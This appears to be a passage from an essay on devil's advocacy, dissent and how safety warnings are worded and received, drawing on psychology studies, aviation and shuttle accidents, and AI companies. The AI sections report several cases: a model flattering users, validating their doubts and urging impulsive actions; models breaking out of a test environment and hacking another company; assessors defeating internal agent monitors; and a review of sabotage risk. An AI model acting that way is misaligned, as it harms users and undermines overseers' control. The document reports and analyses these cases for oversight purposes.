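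A counter-plan takes more work than criticism alone, but it is harder to dismiss, because the team has to compare two plans and can't just reply that every plan has flaws. However, Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, doubt that companies can find people willing to contradict a colleague's plan completely.

### Whether it improves decisions

In a 1986 laboratory study, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared both procedures with consensus, in which a group talks until everyone can accept the decision. Both procedures led to better decisions, but people in the consensus groups were more satisfied. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) then studied fast-rising middle managers over a longer period. Groups that used either procedure again made better decisions than consensus groups, and their members said they had reconsidered their own assumptions more.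 But those members were also less willing to accept the group's decision, which could be a problem if they have to carry it out.

*Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) compared the two procedures with an expert's recommendation given without criticism. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose better solutions than the other groups. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments also favoured devil's advocacy over expert advice alone.

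It is less clear which procedure is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Those using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. Chanin and Simko repeated the 1986 design with a business game, and the groups using dialectical inquiry did better. However, they had only four student groups and two manager groups per procedure. They also measured success by how much the groups invested in factories and research, which doesn't show whether the money was well spent. Their participants preferred both procedures to consensus, contrary to the 1986 result, so people don't always resent structured criticism.

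Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from the previous fifty years. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case studies in real organisations supported dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad points out that only the case studies involved leaders. This matters for AI companies because a student with no boss in the room can argue against a plan more easily than a researcher whose department head wrote it.

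An appointed critic may help partly by getting other people to say what they know. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, studied groups in which each member had a clue the others lacked, and the groups could find the best answer only by combining the clues. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely. A safety team can easily be in this position if one person knows what is in the training data and another knows where the test questions came from. A critic who knows neither fact can still ask whether the model has already seen the questions.

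Roberto (2012) explains that the researchers told the devil's advocates to question assumptions, probe people's reasoning and encourage them to think differently. Someone could follow these instructions gently or aggressively, and the researchers didn't watch the devil's advocates at work, so the results can't show which approach helped more. But the groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal friction. Waddell and colleagues warn that this could make the chosen solution harder to carry out, and recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive argument. They also think the technique may help less when the crucial information is harder to bring together.

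### Sincere opponents

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that a critic playing a part could have the same effect as one who meant it. In an early experiment, described in Spirituality & Health, groups of four people, separated by partitions, discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All of them favoured a low sum. Each then read messages that appeared to come from the other three, but the experimenters had written them in advance.

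In some groups all three messages supported a low sum. In others, one person argued for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases. People who faced a sincere opponent later listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their own position.

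The article's conclusion that a devil's advocate does the opposite of what people hope for may be too strong. The article compares a devil's advocate with a sincere opponent, which shows that sincerity helps, but not that a devil's advocate is worse than no critic.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether it helps if the group knows what the devil's advocate really thinks. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice who typed scripted objections. Some accomplices were sincere opponents. The others were devil's advocates whose real opinion was unknown, known to match the majority's, or known to match the objections. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could.

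People who had faced a sincere opponent produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who had faced any of the three kinds of devil's advocate. Being asked to argue the objections removed the benefit even when the devil's advocate was known to believe them. The accomplice typed the same words either way, so the difference can't have come from tone.

Finding a fault in a test is a different task from producing many solutions, and may take only one good question. The critics also had to follow a script, so they couldn't respond to what people wrote. A real critic of either kind can notice an evasive answer and ask again, as Achmiz did with Davis.

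Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied an outcome closer to error correction, namely whether groups looked mainly for information that supported the option they already preferred. A group deciding on a release would show this bias if it asked to see all eight test results that favoured release but only two of the eight that didn't. The study put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three people preferred the same option beforehand, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

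Real disagreement did more to prevent one-sided searches for evidence than a devil's advocate did. This seemed to be largely because members who know that a colleague really disagrees become less confident, and so more willing to look at unwelcome evidence. A reviewer who suspects a flaw but can't yet prove it may therefore help just by saying so, if that sends the team back to the results.

Sincere and assigned opposition can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) asked groups of three to divide money between two options over several decisions, to study escalation, the tendency to keep putting resources into a failing choice. Groups escalated less when their members had disagreed beforehand and they also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps the procedure gave the real disagreement more time.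 A department head who knows that one researcher has doubts could therefore appoint someone else as devil's advocate and ask the doubter to speak sincerely.

A company cannot order people to disagree sincerely, so an appointed critic can be worth having when there would otherwise be no critic, even if a sincere one would be better. Suppose each of five people in a meeting has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw, independently of the others. There is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that nobody notices it, and so nobody can sincerely object. If an appointed critic would find the flaw in one fifth of those cases, the company would catch another 12% of such flaws.

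### Why a known role weakens the challenge

An objection from a colleague who was free to agree is itself evidence of a flaw. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a safety test is flawed, and a certain reviewer objects to 80% of flawed tests and 20% of sound ones. If this reviewer objects, the chance of a flaw rises to 50% before anyone has considered the argument. A devil's advocate objects to every test, so the chance stays at 20% until somebody examines the argument, which busy people may not do.

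Another problem with devil's advocates is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending, as Nemeth points out in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. A good enough answer might change a sincere opponent's mind, which gives you a reason to look for one, but a devil's advocate will keep objecting until the exercise ends. A language model told to object presumably has the same disadvantage.

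A group may also become too confident after its plan survives a weak challenge. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance of a flaw, and that the devil's advocate would find 30% of flaws. If the advocate finds nothing, the chance of a flaw should fall only to about 15%. A team that believes the advocate finds 90% of flaws will estimate it at about 2%. People who see in the minutes that someone argued against the release may also be discouraged from looking further.

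In the same interview, however, Nemeth says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that one challenger can free others to think for themselves even if the challenger is wrong. Her research suggests that a sincere challenger does this best, but a devil's advocate who asks an awkward question may still make it easier for someone else to admit to having wondered the same thing.

### Objective and carping critics

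The experiment that bears most directly on tone is in Valacich and Schwenk (1995), *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making*. It compared two versions of a devil's advocate's critique of a recommended decision, both presented as a consultant's report on paper. One version was objective and unemotional, and the other was emotional and "carping". Participants worked alone, in face-to-face groups, or in groups that communicated by computer.

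People who read the objective critique made better decisions than those who read the carping one. Groups that met in person and read the carping critique considered the fewest alternatives and reached the poorest solutions, yet they needed the fewest rounds of voting to agree. A manager who judged the meetings by how quickly they reached agreement would have wrongly concluded that the carping critique helped.

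Valacich and Schwenk's experiment fills a gap in the research on rudeness. Its participants read criticism of the decision they were considering, whereas the insults in the Israeli hospital trial were not about the teams' decisions. A carping tone was still associated with worse results. Fear of the critic is an unlikely explanation, because the critic existed only on paper and had no power over the participants' careers. The harm must have come from how people read the critique or discussed it afterwards.

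Valacich and Schwenk don't establish how the harm happened. Perhaps once one person mocked the report, the others felt free to ignore it, which would happen more easily face to face. Whatever the critique's tone, people working alone or by computer also considered more alternatives than people meeting in person, who have to take turns to speak. A team that expects an irritating review could ask each member to read it alone and write down which points might be right before anyone discusses it.

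The experiment isolates the effect of tone only if the two reports made the same points equally clearly, and emotional writing can easily obscure a good point. It compared a carping critic with an objective one, so it doesn't show whether a company whose only available critic is carping should do without one. It also doesn't show that gentler criticism is always better, because an objective critique can be blunt. The result supports the direct, low-intensity wording in the first section's table, but not hinting at problems.

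### Anthropic's internal critics

AI companies also appoint critics, but usually leave them free to agree. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for ways the company's methods for making its models behave as intended could fail. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2024) connects this work to a requirement for internal review in the company's safety policy. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team, wrote on LessWrong (as evhub) that one of its core responsibilities was finding places where Anthropic might be making a safety mistake, and he invited outsiders to suggest some. He promised to read every reply but expected to answer few, to avoid revealing anything private.

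The team's members are assigned to criticise, but they are free to reach their own conclusions. Their objections can therefore be informative, like those of the reviewer who could have approved the test. Nemeth's result is still a reason for caution, because colleagues may discount a sincere objection if they see it as something the team is paid to produce.

The team's best-documented review concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model might take on its own initiative. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of such actions by Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger reviewed the report for the stress-testing team, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed it from outside. Bowman said in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment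 Safety Case*, that the internal team had all the same information, checked the facts and did much of its own analysis.

Both sets of reviewers agreed with the conclusion about the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues didn't accept every objection. They thought more time would have resolved some of the disagreements, but published the report and the reviews without waiting for consensus. This let readers see the objections even where the internal critics hadn't persuaded their colleagues, although the company that employed those critics also released their review.

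Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and working with the reviewers led them to substantially revise their account of how sabotage might happen. The work also supported changes to training meant to make the models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Bowman and colleagues don't say how much of this came from the reviewers and how much from writing the report.

However, little depended on the outcome of these reviews. Anthropic (2025) explains that Opus 4 hadn't crossed the capability threshold at which its safety policy would rely on such a report, and describes the reviews as a trial of a possible accountability process. Criticism is easier to welcome when it can't delay a release. People who think power and incentives matter most would want to see what happens when reviewers oppose a release.

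### METR's reviews

METR is better placed to object than an internal team, because Anthropic doesn't employ METR's staff. Bowman said that METR had no financial relationship with the company. But METR depended on Anthropic for much of its evidence, and had to assume that the company gave many of its answers in good faith.

The two reviews of the 2025 report were not fully independent either. METR (2025) received a draft of the internal team's review, the complete risk report and written answers, and interviewed important employees. Reading the draft probably helped METR find weak points faster, but it makes the two endorsements less convincing together. Suppose a reviewer endorses 95% of correct conclusions and 40% of wrong ones. One endorsement multiplies the odds that the conclusion is correct by about 2.4, and two independent ones multiply them by about 5.6. If METR had just followed the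 internal team, its endorsement would have added nothing, so the combined effect of the two endorsements is presumably somewhere between 2.4 and 5.6.

When METR (2026) reviewed a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, it again received the internal team's draft. Anthropic also showed METR five passages that the public couldn't see and answered more than two dozen questions.

METR warned in 2025 that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review, and that checking a company's claims would become more important over time. The warning is direct without being hostile, and it is useful even to someone who accepts METR's endorsement, because it shows what the endorsement depends on.

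Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, also had the authority to request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentator's newsletter. The newsletter recommends that the trust request one next time, at the very least.

### Assessors inside the companies

Embedded assessors work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company.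 The assessors couldn't question the model involved or directly access data about the relevant infrastructure, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

An assigned critic has the least need to be persuasive when they can demonstrate the flaw, as in the Anthropic exercise. If the assessor can get past a monitor, the company can repeat the attack and watch the monitor fail. The result doesn't depend on whether the assessor sincerely believed beforehand that the monitor was weak, or on how politely they describe the attack. A critic who objects to the reasoning in a risk report has to persuade someone before anything changes. Companies should probably ask appointed critics for demonstrations whenever possible, and worry most about tone and sincerity when the critic can only argue.

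The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host embedded assessors. According to Charnock and colleagues, Dario Amodei said Anthropic was committing to this unilaterally and promised an ongoing arrangement. Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. The value of these promises depends on the terms. Assessors might publish a detailed report, a summary or only a statement that a review took place, and outsiders would learn very little from such a statement.

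The power to redact can matter as much as a veto. A company may redact an assessment to protect legitimate secrets, or because it fears findings that could damage its reputation or expose it to legal action, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Charnock and colleagues propose letting companies remove only sensitive information, while assessors keep editorial control and say whether the missing material affects their conclusions.

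Making a problem public doesn't ensure that anyone will fix it. Charnock and colleagues recommend making a senior employee formally responsible for the company's response, and taking serious unresolved problems to the board or another oversight body. They also want the company to publish which recommendations it will adopt. Under these rules, a manager who disliked an assessor's manner would still have to respond to the criticism.

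Assessors also rely on staff to tell them where to look, which could be difficult at OpenAI. In October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that, by one researcher's account, was over how they had communicated with METR.

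## How safety warnings were worded and received in aviation and spaceflight

Accident investigators have sometimes recovered the exact words of a warning to a superior and the reply. These records show what people say when lives are at stake, but we can't test whether a differently worded warning would have changed the outcome.

### Air Florida Flight 90

On 13 January 1982, a Boeing 737 took off from Washington in heavy snow, hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people. Ice had blocked pressure probes in the engines, so the instruments showed takeoff thrust while the engines were producing much less. The first officer was flying, but only the captain had the authority to abandon a takeoff.

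The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the exchange, with times, in *Boeing 737-200*. Early in the takeoff run the first officer said, "That don't seem right, does it?" Seven seconds later he said that it wasn't right, and the captain answered, "Yes it is, there is eighty." The captain was citing the plane's speed in knots, which gave the first officer no information about the engines. The first officer replied, "Naw, I don't think that's right," then wavered with "maybe it is". When the captain called out 120 knots, the first officer said, "I don't know."

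The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, calculated in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1982) that the crew could have stopped safely at any speed up to 120 knots, so they had just over 20 seconds after the first officer's first remark to abandon the takeoff. The NTSB found that the first officer had expressed his doubt clearly but not assertively, and that the captain might have acted if the first officer had told him outright to stop.

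The first officer's remarks were not direct by the standard in the first section, because he said that something was wrong but not what it was or what the captain should do. Deference may not have been the reason, though. People who had flown with him said he wouldn't hesitate to speak up if he knew that something specific was wrong, but in this case he didn't know what was wrong. Before takeoff he had noticed a difference between the two engines' readings and attributed it to hot exhaust from the plane in front.

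He could have admitted his uncertainty and still said directly what to do: "I don't know what's wrong, but we should stop." The NTSB notes that a crew doesn't need to diagnose a problem before abandoning a takeoff. Likewise, researchers who find a safety test's results odd could ask for a delay even if they can't yet explain them.

A different tone could plausibly have saved this flight, since the captain had the authority and time to stop. Contempt for him would not have helped. But even a plain "Stop" might have led to an argument, because he was looking at the same instruments and had little experience flying jets in snow.

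### Softened speech in other cockpits

The linguist Charlotte Linde and two colleagues tested whether softened speech tends to fail. Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986), in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, divided the transcripts of eight accidents, including Air Florida's, into 1,725 utterances. They rated how much each speaker softened or sharpened a remark, on a scale with four levels:

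- **aggravated:** "Listen, close that damn window right now";
- **direct:** "Close the window";
- **slightly softened:** "Would you close the window?";
- **highly softened:** "Please, would you mind closing the window?"

Crew members softened their requests more when speaking to superiors than to subordinates, and less once the whole crew recognised a problem or an emergency. Other crew members were more likely to drop a new topic if it was raised in softened language, and captains were less likely to adopt softened suggestions.

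This is good evidence against hinting, but people hedge when they are unsure, so captains may have been turning down weaker ideas and not just softer ones. The comparison also covered only 62 suggestions. Aggravated speech was too rare to divide into levels, so the study supports plain speaking but provides little evidence about harshness. A topic also counted as successful if anyone else took it up, so the Air Florida warning would presumably count as a success because the captain answered it.

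Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, asked 157 pilots from three American airlines to write down exactly what they would say to a colleague who was making a mistake, such as flying towards a storm. Captains mostly gave commands, such as "Turn 30° right", while first officers mostly hinted. One hint, "That return at 25 miles looks mean", describes the storm on the radar but leaves the captain to work out what to do.

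When the risk was higher, statements of shared obligation, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now," rose from 4% to 16% of first officers' requests, but hints remained the most common. A smaller comparison found the same difference between ranks among women. Some European first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk was high, so hinting is not inevitable.

A further 63 pilots rated how effective each kind of request would be at getting them to act. Captains and first officers both preferred statements of shared obligation to commands, even when the risk was high. They also rated requests that came with a reason as more effective and no less direct. But Fischer and Orasanu had defined an effective request partly as one that kept a good atmosphere in the crew, which put commands at a disadvantage. Captains also rated hints from first officers as more effective than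 commands from them. They may have been overconfident about hints, since a captain who misses one may never learn of it.

### Graded assertiveness

Airlines have tried to solve this problem by teaching graded assertiveness, in which a speaker starts mildly and becomes more explicit each time the listener fails to act. One common version, PACE, has four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The wording below is invented.

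| Step | During takeoff | Before releasing an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | "Does that thrust reading look right to you?" | "Has anyone checked whether these questions are in the training data?" |
| Alert | "The other engine gauges are too low for that thrust." | "Forty of the 200 are, so the pass doesn't tell us how the model treats new requests." |
| Challenge | "We should abandon this takeoff." | "We shouldn't release on Friday. We need to rerun the test first." |
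| Emergency | "Stop now." | "I'm asking the safety committee to halt the release today." |

The Air Florida first officer gave a vague alert and then backed down. Had he followed the procedure taught in training, he would have moved on to a challenge as soon as the captain dismissed the alert.

The early steps let the listener correct a mistaken speaker, and the later ones are forceful without being hostile. If both people have had the training, the captain can also recognise a challenge as standard procedure and is less likely to feel insulted. Four steps take time, so a first officer with 20 seconds left should probably start at the third. A release decision usually leaves time for all four, though a team could waste that time by spending a week on probing questions.

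This training took a long time to become established. In 1979, the NTSB asked the FAA to urge airlines to teach first officers to be assertive and captains to welcome participation. Three years later, the NTSB found that many airlines, including Air Florida, put little or no emphasis on such training. After a 2009 crash in which a first officer did not press the captain to give up a landing approach, the NTSB asked for compulsory role-playing exercises for both ranks, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

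It is also hard to show that the training works. Accidents are so rare that a single one can greatly change an airline's accident rate, so a fall after training may be due to chance (Flight Safety Foundation, 1990).

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) studied behaviour in 172 cockpit transcripts for *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*. Speaking up and listening both changed over the decades in which airlines introduced crew training, but only where power distance was low, meaning that people were less willing to accept inequalities of rank. Noort and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the training partly worked. Other aspects of flying also changed in those decades, so this evidence is weaker than a trial's. If they are right, a company with a steep hierarchy can't expect much from teaching its junior researchers to speak up.

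They also found that crews had spoken up about a hazard in all but two of the 172 accidents. Crews may not have voiced every worry, but they were rarely completely silent, and their warnings often failed to prevent the accident.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned about the seals six months earlier.

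Letters of Note's *The result would be a catastrophe* (2009) reproduces the memo that Roger Boisjoly sent on 31 July 1985 to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. Boisjoly wrote that if the recent damage to a nozzle joint occurred in a joint between booster segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether that joint held. If it failed, he wrote, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order – loss of human life."

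Boisjoly's memo does not seem too soft, and it had some effect. In a notebook entry quoted by the Online Ethics Center, he wrote that an attempt to form a team to work on the seals had virtually failed in July, and that the memo "finally got some response". The official team first met on 15 August. But Boisjoly's boss marked the memo as private to the company, and very few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to the presidential commission that investigated the accident.

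The shuttle flew safely five more times between the memo and the loss of Challenger. Those flights were weak evidence that Boisjoly had exaggerated. If the seals had a one in ten chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, five flights in a row would still succeed 59% of the time.

#### The night before the launch

The forecast for the night before the launch was 18°F (−8°C). Boisjoly recalls in *Telecon Meeting* that he and others spent the day trying to persuade Thiokol's engineering managers to oppose any launch below 53°F (12°C), roughly the temperature of the coldest launch so far. He had helped inspect the boosters after that launch and had seen that a lot of hot gas had got past the seals.

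That evening, Thiokol's staff in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. According to testimony at the commission's hearings, it went roughly as follows:

1. Thiokol's engineers presented their evidence, and the company recommended against launching below 53°F.
2. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineering manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.
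3. Larry Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"
4. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer among themselves. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch again. Jerry Mason, a senior executive, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.
5. After about half an hour they rejoined the call and recommended launching. The engineers who still disagreed did not say so to NASA.

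A different tone from NASA seems more likely to have changed the outcome than a different tone from Boisjoly. The engineers had already persuaded Thiokol to recommend against launching, and Hardy had said he would respect such a recommendation. If he and Mulloy had calmly asked what else Thiokol knew about cold seals, the company might have kept to its position. But NASA was a very important customer, and Thiokol's managers might have given way just as quickly if NASA had expressed its disappointment politely.

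The managers had reason to question the evidence. Gas had also got past the seals on a much warmer flight, and Boisjoly told the commission that he hadn't been able to quantify his concern. But a manager can question weak evidence without being appalled, and an explanation of why the seals also leaked on a warm day would have been more useful than a reversal.

#### The commission and Vaughan

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* called the launch decision flawed because the people who made it lacked vital information. NASA's most senior launch officials had not been on the teleconference and didn't know that Thiokol had first recommended against the launch, or that its engineers still opposed it. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

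Diane Vaughan argues that NASA and Thiokol had come to see the risk as normal. They had examined damage to the seals after earlier flights and, following their usual procedures, accepted it each time. By January 1986 an engineer needed strong quantitative evidence to reopen the question, and Boisjoly's worry didn't meet that standard.

If the commission was right, someone in Boisjoly's position might have prevented the launch by telephoning a more senior official. If Vaughan was right, that official might well have consulted Mulloy, heard that the seals were an acceptable risk, and gone ahead. Hardy's promise not to overrule the contractor suggests that people could still have stopped the launch that night, despite the earlier acceptance of the risk. But accepting it was normal enough by then that opponents of the launch had to prove the seals were dangerous, when Thiokol should have had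 to prove they were safe.

### Columbia

A piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch on 16 January 2003. The damage let hot gas into the wing when the shuttle returned on 1 February, and all seven people on board died. NASA had become used to foam loss, which had occurred to varying degrees for almost 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *E-Mail to Columbia Discounted Danger*.

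The people who examined the launch films were more worried. None of the 12 camera sites on the ground had a clear image of the impact, and nobody had ever seen such a large piece of debris strike so late in the ascent (NASA, 2011). Bob Page, who led the group, asked shuttle manager Wayne Hale to get images of the wing in orbit, which would have meant asking the military. Hale agreed to look into it. The accident board's account, published by Spaceflight Now, lists this as the first of three requests for images. It also lists at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

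NASA never obtained the images. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked who needed them, found nobody who would state a formal requirement, and ended the effort. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised this because engineers had to show that there was a danger before they could get the images that might have shown it.

Rodney Rocha, an engineer helping to assess the damage, had made one of the three requests, asking by e-mail whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help. When he learned that managers weren't going to ask for it, he drafted a much stronger message on 22 January. *Email message shows shuttle engineer's concern* (CBS News, 2003) reports that he called the failure to request pictures "bordering on irresponsible". He also cited NASA's own safety posters, which said "If it's not safe, say so", and added that the matter was that serious.

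Rocha never sent it. He later told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. NASA's managers had assured the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* found that this was not true.

We can't know whether the e-mail would have worked. Ham wanted to know who needed the images, and the e-mail would have given her a clear answer from someone on the assessment team. But the managers already believed foam was not a threat to the shuttle. Even good pictures would have helped only if NASA had managed a difficult repair or rescue.

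The draft's strong wording may also have made it harder to send. An engineer takes a bigger risk by calling a superior's decision nearly irresponsible than by writing, "Without pictures of the wing, we can't tell whether it is safe to return. Please request them today." The second wording is just as direct but accuses nobody. Rocha might have sent it, although he would still have had to go over a manager's head.

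### Soft, withheld and overruled warnings

A warning can fail because it is too soft, because someone withholds it, or because someone with more power overrules it. The Air Florida warning was too soft, and advice to speak more bluntly would have been more useful there than in the other cases.

Rocha withheld his strongest warning, and the Thiokol engineers who kept quiet after their managers changed position withheld theirs. Advice to be blunter would have done little to help Rocha, because the warning he withheld was already blunt. He needed a manager who would welcome it, or permission to take it to someone else.

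Boisjoly's memo and Thiokol's first recommendation were clear, but managers overruled them or did not pass them on. A rule that only the engineers could withdraw an engineering objection might have done more than any rewording. An equivalent rule at an AI company would block a release a reviewer objects to unless the reviewer withdraws the objection, or a senior person who has heard it directly from the reviewer overrules it in writing.

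The same warning can fail in more than one way. Managers declined three requests for images of Columbia's wing, and nobody received one e-mail about the images. An organisation that fixes only the wording of its warnings could therefore find that they are still declined or never received.

### What accident records leave out

Hindsight makes a correct warning look more obvious than it was. We read Boisjoly's memo knowing that the seals failed, but in 1985 his managers had to weigh it against every other concern about a complicated machine, and most shuttle flights had ended well. We also haven't seen the alarming memos that turned out to be wrong, which makes it easy to blame the managers for ignoring this one.

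The records are also a biased sample, because investigators write long reports about crashes but seldom about flights where someone said "Stop" and the captain stopped. The records therefore mostly omit blunt warnings that worked and blunt warnings that were false alarms, including any that delayed a safe flight or led people to stop listening to the person who gave them.

We can infer little from accidents alone, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. At each of two hypothetical airlines, crews give 1,000 warnings of real danger.

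| Airline | Type of warning | Number given | Share that prevent an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Soft | 500 | 60% | 200 |
| A | Blunt | 500 | 90% | 50 |
| B | Soft | 800 | 75% | 200 |
| B | Blunt | 200 | 75% | 50 |

Suppose two airlines have each had 250 accidents, and a soft warning preceded 80% of the accidents at each. At airline A, blunt warnings work much better than soft ones. At airline B, they work no better, and soft warnings appear in more accident reports than blunt ones only because crews give them more often. An investigator who read all 500 reports couldn't tell which airline would benefit from assertiveness training.

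Noort and colleagues deliberately left out normal flights and close calls, where a warning may have prevented an accident, so the fact that crews spoke up before 170 of 172 accidents doesn't show that speaking up is useless. Goguen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing suggestions that captains accepted with suggestions they ignored on the same flights, but all eight flights also ended in accidents.

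Less serious incidents are useful to study because their outcomes vary widely. Pandolfo (2025), in *Safety listening*, analysed 412 incidents and found that when people engaged with a colleague's concern, the team regained a more accurate understanding of the situation, which made the incident less severe. This finding is about the listener's response. Comparable evidence on the speaker's tone would have to include harsh warnings that prevented an accident as well as those that were wrong.

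## Warnings that were missed or overruled inside AI companies

AI companies have no equivalent of a cockpit voice recorder, so outsiders seldom learn the exact words of an internal warning. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, however, company reports and journalists have revealed much about who noticed the problem, who decided what to do and what happened next. OpenAI has admitted mistakes in two of these cases, and people at OpenAI and Anthropic are still arguing about whether their leaders are making a mistake in the third.

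### A model that "felt" slightly off

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which the company acknowledged could affect their mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday.

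Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, along with safety tests that could block a launch but mostly concerned malicious users. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company measures how they react. Finally, experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks".

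Before OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, the automated tests generally looked good and users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. People at the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' impressions but launched it anyway. A week later, the company described this decision as "the wrong call".

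OpenAI therefore let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule a mild, qualitative warning, which Willison (2025) thought was the biggest mistake. But the warning may not have been overruled because it was mild. OpenAI quotes one word from the testers and paraphrases the rest, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone recommended a delay or used stronger language than "slightly off". Whoever made the decision also recognised that the testers' doubts were a possible reason not to launch.

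If the paraphrase is accurate, the testers' warning was indirect, since they specified neither a problem nor a remedy. Colleagues could have checked a specific complaint, such as "It agrees with me when I'm wrong", in an afternoon. The testers, like the first officer on the Air Florida flight, may not have known what was wrong, but they could still have asked directly for a delay.

The A/B test results also deserved less weight than OpenAI gave them. OpenAI thinks the update became sycophantic partly because the company had trained it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers because people often like being flattered. The A/B tests used the same kind of ratings, among other measures, so they were poorly suited to revealing the problem.

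A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether an A/B test can detect the fault behind a tester's warning. Suppose that 10% of updates have a serious fault, and that testers say an update feels off for 60% of the faulty ones and 15% of the sound ones. When testers say an update feels off, the chance that it is faulty is then about 31%. Suppose also that users like 90% of sound updates but only 45% of those with an ordinary fault, such as rambling answers. A good A/B test result then lowers the chance of a fault to about 18%. But if the fault is flattery, and users like flattering updates as often as sound ones, a good result leaves the chance at 31%.

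OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers think a model feels off. If they think so before most launches, including successful ones, the company had some reason to discount their concern. It also had few past cases to learn from, because it had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year.

In its account of May 2025, OpenAI promised several changes:

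- to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good;
- to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- to test for sycophancy before launches;
- to let volunteers try some models early and give direct feedback;
- to announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

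None of these changes requires testers to word their doubts differently. The first is probably the most important, because it gives those doubts a formal role in the decision. The best evidence that it works would be OpenAI blocking a launch because of testers' impressions even though the numbers looked good. The company could also ask each tester to end their feedback with "launch", "delay" or "don't know" and a sentence of explanation. This would make vague warnings more direct without requiring testers to be brave.

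### The signs before the Hugging Face attack

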